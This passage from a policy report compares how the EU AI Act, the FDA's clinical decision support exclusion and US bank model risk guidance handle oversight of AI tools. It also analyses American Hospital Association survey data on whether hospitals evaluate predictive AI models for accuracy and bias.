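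The amendment also allows, but does not require, operators to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias in a tool. They may do this only if it is strictly necessary, other data would not be sufficient, and no other party has access to the sensitive data. The last condition could cause trouble for a small operator that needs an outside tester to compare error rates between ethnic groups.

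### Medical software in the United States

In December 2016 Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA does not regulate such software as a device, so it can reach a hospital without the agency having reviewed its accuracy. The exclusion has four conditions, which the agency went through at a public event in March 2026, transcribed in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026):

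1. The software does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or certain signals and patterns, such as a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or treatment guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

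The X-ray tool fails the first condition. The FDA's latest guidance, from 29 January 2026, mentions software that determines the size, shape or location of a suspected nodule. Such a tool remains a device even if a radiologist could easily check it. Software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers fails the third condition and also remains a device. The exclusion therefore covers only tools whose intended users already have medical knowledge.

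The FDA recommends that, to meet the fourth condition, the software or its labelling describe in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm. The description should cover the results of clinical studies and the data, so that professionals can judge whether the data represent their patients. For each patient, the software should also flag relevant gaps, such as a missing or unexpected value.

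All this supplies knowledge about the tool but not about medicine. In one of the FDA's examples, software suggests treatments for kidney failure, and the agency expects the professional to have "sufficient time and training" to understand the guidelines behind the suggestions. A clinic manager doesn't have this training, but can still use the FDA's list to ask a supplier for information, such as which hospitals the data came from, and pass the answers to a radiologist.

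The FDA holds that a professional who has to act urgently is unlikely to have time for an independent review, so software for time-critical decisions fails the fourth condition. Its examples include sepsis alarms and software that predicts a patient's risk of a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours. If the same software predicts a longer-term risk from information such as weight, smoking and blood pressure, the FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules.

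The boundary between these cases is unclear. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, notes that the FDA did not resolve when a decision counts as time-critical. At the March event, an FDA official said that software can sometimes meet the condition even if it warns of harm within 24 hours.

The heart-risk example also reflects a policy the FDA adopted in January 2026. The agency still regards software that gives a single recommendation, instead of a list of options, as failing the third condition, but it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A doctor who sees one recommendation has no alternatives on the screen to compare it with, so the independent review becomes more important.

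However, the FDA has not specified how a developer should show that professionals can carry out this review. According to its guidance, some developers may need to test how people use the software. When asked at the March event what kind of test would be enough, the official said the agency had no specific recommendations but might ask for such evidence if it had doubts. The official also said that software built on a large language model may meet the condition if it sufficiently enables independent review.

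A convincing test would include planted errors. Without such a test, a developer could provide all the recommended information and still not know whether doctors use it. The exclusion also concerns the supplier's product and does not require the hospital to test it. By contrast, a federal rule requires clinical laboratories that introduce an FDA-cleared test to check the manufacturer's performance figures on site.

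### Banks and effective challenge

Bank regulators focus on the model rather than its individual answers. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other US agencies replaced their 2011 guidance with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It recommends "effective challenge" from a model's development through its use, meaning that objective experts critically analyse the model and get the bank to make changes where needed.

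These experts need appropriate expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough influence in the organisation to bring about changes. If a bank wants to use a new model to decide on loans, a sales manager whose bonus depends on the number of loans may not want to look for its faults. A junior analyst may find a serious fault but be unable to stop the launch. The AI Act's requirement for "competence, training and authority" covers much of this but not independence, so Article 26 would let a clinic assign oversight to the person who chose the tool.

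Under the guidance, reviewers examine the model's design, assumptions and data, then compare its outputs with real-world outcomes. After launch, the bank monitors whether the model still works as customers, products and markets change. Validation generally comes before first use. If an urgent need prevents this, the bank should tell the people concerned about the model's limits and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely.

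The same principles apply to models that a bank buys, even though the supplier may keep the code, data or methods secret. The bank should learn about the model's design, development data and performance, and should check for itself whether the model is accurate and suits its purpose. Its own staff or an outside party can do the validation. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the new expectations for purchased models as streamlined compared with those of 2011. These expectations still come closest to what the X-ray clinic needs, because they let an operator hire experts to validate a model but not simply accept the supplier's word.

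But the agencies state that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank just for departing from it. They may still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the three agencies, notes that the guidance applies to small community banks only within limits. Smaller banks normally follow their own practices, although they are probably less likely to have model experts on staff.

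The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". It covers a conventional credit-scoring model but not a chatbot that advises customers on loans. The bank has to work out suitable controls for the chatbot on its own. CRA's consultancy report *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) says the agencies plan to request information about these newer systems.

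This table compares the three sets of rules:

| | EU AI Act, high-risk tools | US exclusion for medical software | US bank guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's part | Make oversight possible | Make the basis of recommendations reviewable | Give the bank information, though some may stay secret |
| Reviewer | People the operator assigns | The health professional who uses the software | Objective experts from inside or outside the bank |
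| What they review | The tool's operation and output | The basis of each recommendation | The model as a whole |
| Source of subject knowledge | The operator has to find competent people | The FDA assumes the professional has it | The bank should find experts |
| Legal force | Binding, but not until December 2027 or August 2028 | The statute is binding, the FDA's guidance is not | Not enforceable |

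Of the three, the bank guidance would do the most to make up for an operator's lack of knowledge, but it has the least legal force. The US medical exclusion helps least, because it works only if the knowledge is already there. None of them sets a minimum number of cases or a required sensitivity, so an operator may comply fully and still have only weak evidence about its tool.

### What US hospitals report

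In 2024 the American Hospital Association asked hospitals about predictive AI in their patient-record systems. This includes models that estimate a patient's risk of returning to hospital or the chance that someone will miss an appointment. About 71% of hospitals used such models, and most of those reported evaluating them:

| What the hospital evaluated | At least some models | All or most models | Answered "don't know" |
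|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Performance after introduction | 79% | 58% | 18% |

Only about 3% of hospitals reported evaluating no models for accuracy, and about 5% reported evaluating none for bias. The other hospitals that did not answer "yes" did not know. The survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's IT, typically the chief information officer. But IT staff shared responsibility for evaluating the models in only 41% of hospitals, while 66% gave it to a special committee and 60% to department heads. Some of the "don't know" answers may therefore come from hospitals where a committee had tested the models without the IT department knowing, and others from hospitals where nobody had tested them.

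The hospitals reported these percentages themselves, and the percentages don't show how good the evaluations were. A hospital could have tested a model on 50 patients or 5,000, and checked its output against careful reference answers or against billing codes. The models also differ greatly in how much harm they can do. Among hospitals with predictive AI, 67% used it for scheduling and 61% for billing. A hospital that had tested six of its ten models could reasonably answer "most", even if one of the four untested models was the one that warned of sepsis.

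Only 51% of the hospitals responded. The analysts gave more weight to the answers of hospitals whose size, location, ownership and other features made a response less likely. This helps if, for example, small hospitals respond less often than large ones, but not if hospitals that evaluate their models carefully are more willing to answer than similar hospitals that don't. If the hospitals that did not respond used predictive AI just as often but never evaluated it, the true share evaluating their models for accuracy would be about 42% instead of 82%. That is very unlikely, but the hospitals that did not respond could change the figure considerably.

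### Differences between hospitals

The hospitals most like the X-ray clinic use predictive AI least:

| Type of hospital | Share using predictive AI in 2024 |
|---|---|
| More than 400 beds | 96% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 59% |
| Part of a group of hospitals | 86% |
| Independent | 37% |
| Urban | 81% |
| Rural | 56% |

Among hospitals that used predictive AI, small, rural and independent hospitals were also less likely to report testing it locally for accuracy and bias. The same was true of government-owned hospitals and those whose record system did not come from the market leader. The survey did not establish why, but money and staff are likely reasons. An independent hospital has to find its own experts or do without them, while a group of 20 hospitals can have one committee evaluate a model for all of them.

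The percentages may include the same evaluation more than once. If one committee tests a model for 20 hospitals, all 20 may report an evaluation. As with the Epic sepsis models, a result from one site may not hold at another.

Among hospitals with predictive AI, about 80% used models from the supplier of their record system, 52% used models from other companies, and 50% had developed some themselves. Hospitals therefore often faced the same problem as a bank that buys a model.

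### Comparing 2023 with 2024

An earlier analysis of the 2023 survey reported that 61% of hospitals with predictive AI had evaluated it for accuracy and 44% for bias. Next to the 2024 figures of 82% and 74%, this looks like an enormous improvement within a year. But the figures probably measure different things. When the later analysis applied the same categories to both years, it found much smaller changes:

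| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, at least some models | 80% | 82% |
| Accuracy, all or most models | 63% | 71% |
| Bias, at least some models | 73% | 74% |
| Bias, all or most models | 44% | 57% |

The earlier figures of 61% and 44% nearly match the 2023 rows for all or most models, so the earlier analysis probably left out hospitals that had evaluated only some or a few. The remaining two-point difference could come from how the analysts weighted answers or handled missing ones.

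The share of hospitals that evaluated any models therefore hardly changed. The progress came mainly from hospitals that evaluated more of their models than before, especially for bias. Part of the change may also be due to which hospitals responded, because the response rate fell from 58% in 2023 to 51% in 2024.

These answers are more than two years old. They also concern models that predict outcomes or give patients a risk score, so they don't measure how often hospitals test tools that read X-rays or write text.

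### What the figures leave out

The Federal Reserve's guidance describes keeping an inventory of models, with information about each one, as common practice for banks, but it gives no figures on how many of the models banks have validated. An inventory is a sensible start because staff may otherwise forget to test some models. The clinic could make one in an afternoon, listing each tool's version, use, responsible person and last test date.

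The hospital figures also do not directly measure compliance with a legal duty. A hospital could answer "yes" to the question about accuracy without having the independent reviewer that the bank guidance recommends, or the competent person overseeing daily use that the AI Act will require in the EU. A hospital could also assign a well-trained doctor to oversee a model but never measure how many cases the model misses.

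A survey could show more by asking each hospital about one important model, such as the one it uses for sepsis. It could ask when someone last tested the model on the hospital's own patients, how many true cases the test included, who supplied the reference answers and what the hospital changed as a result. An administrator without medical training could copy these details from a test report. If there is no report, the hospital should answer "no" instead of "don't know".
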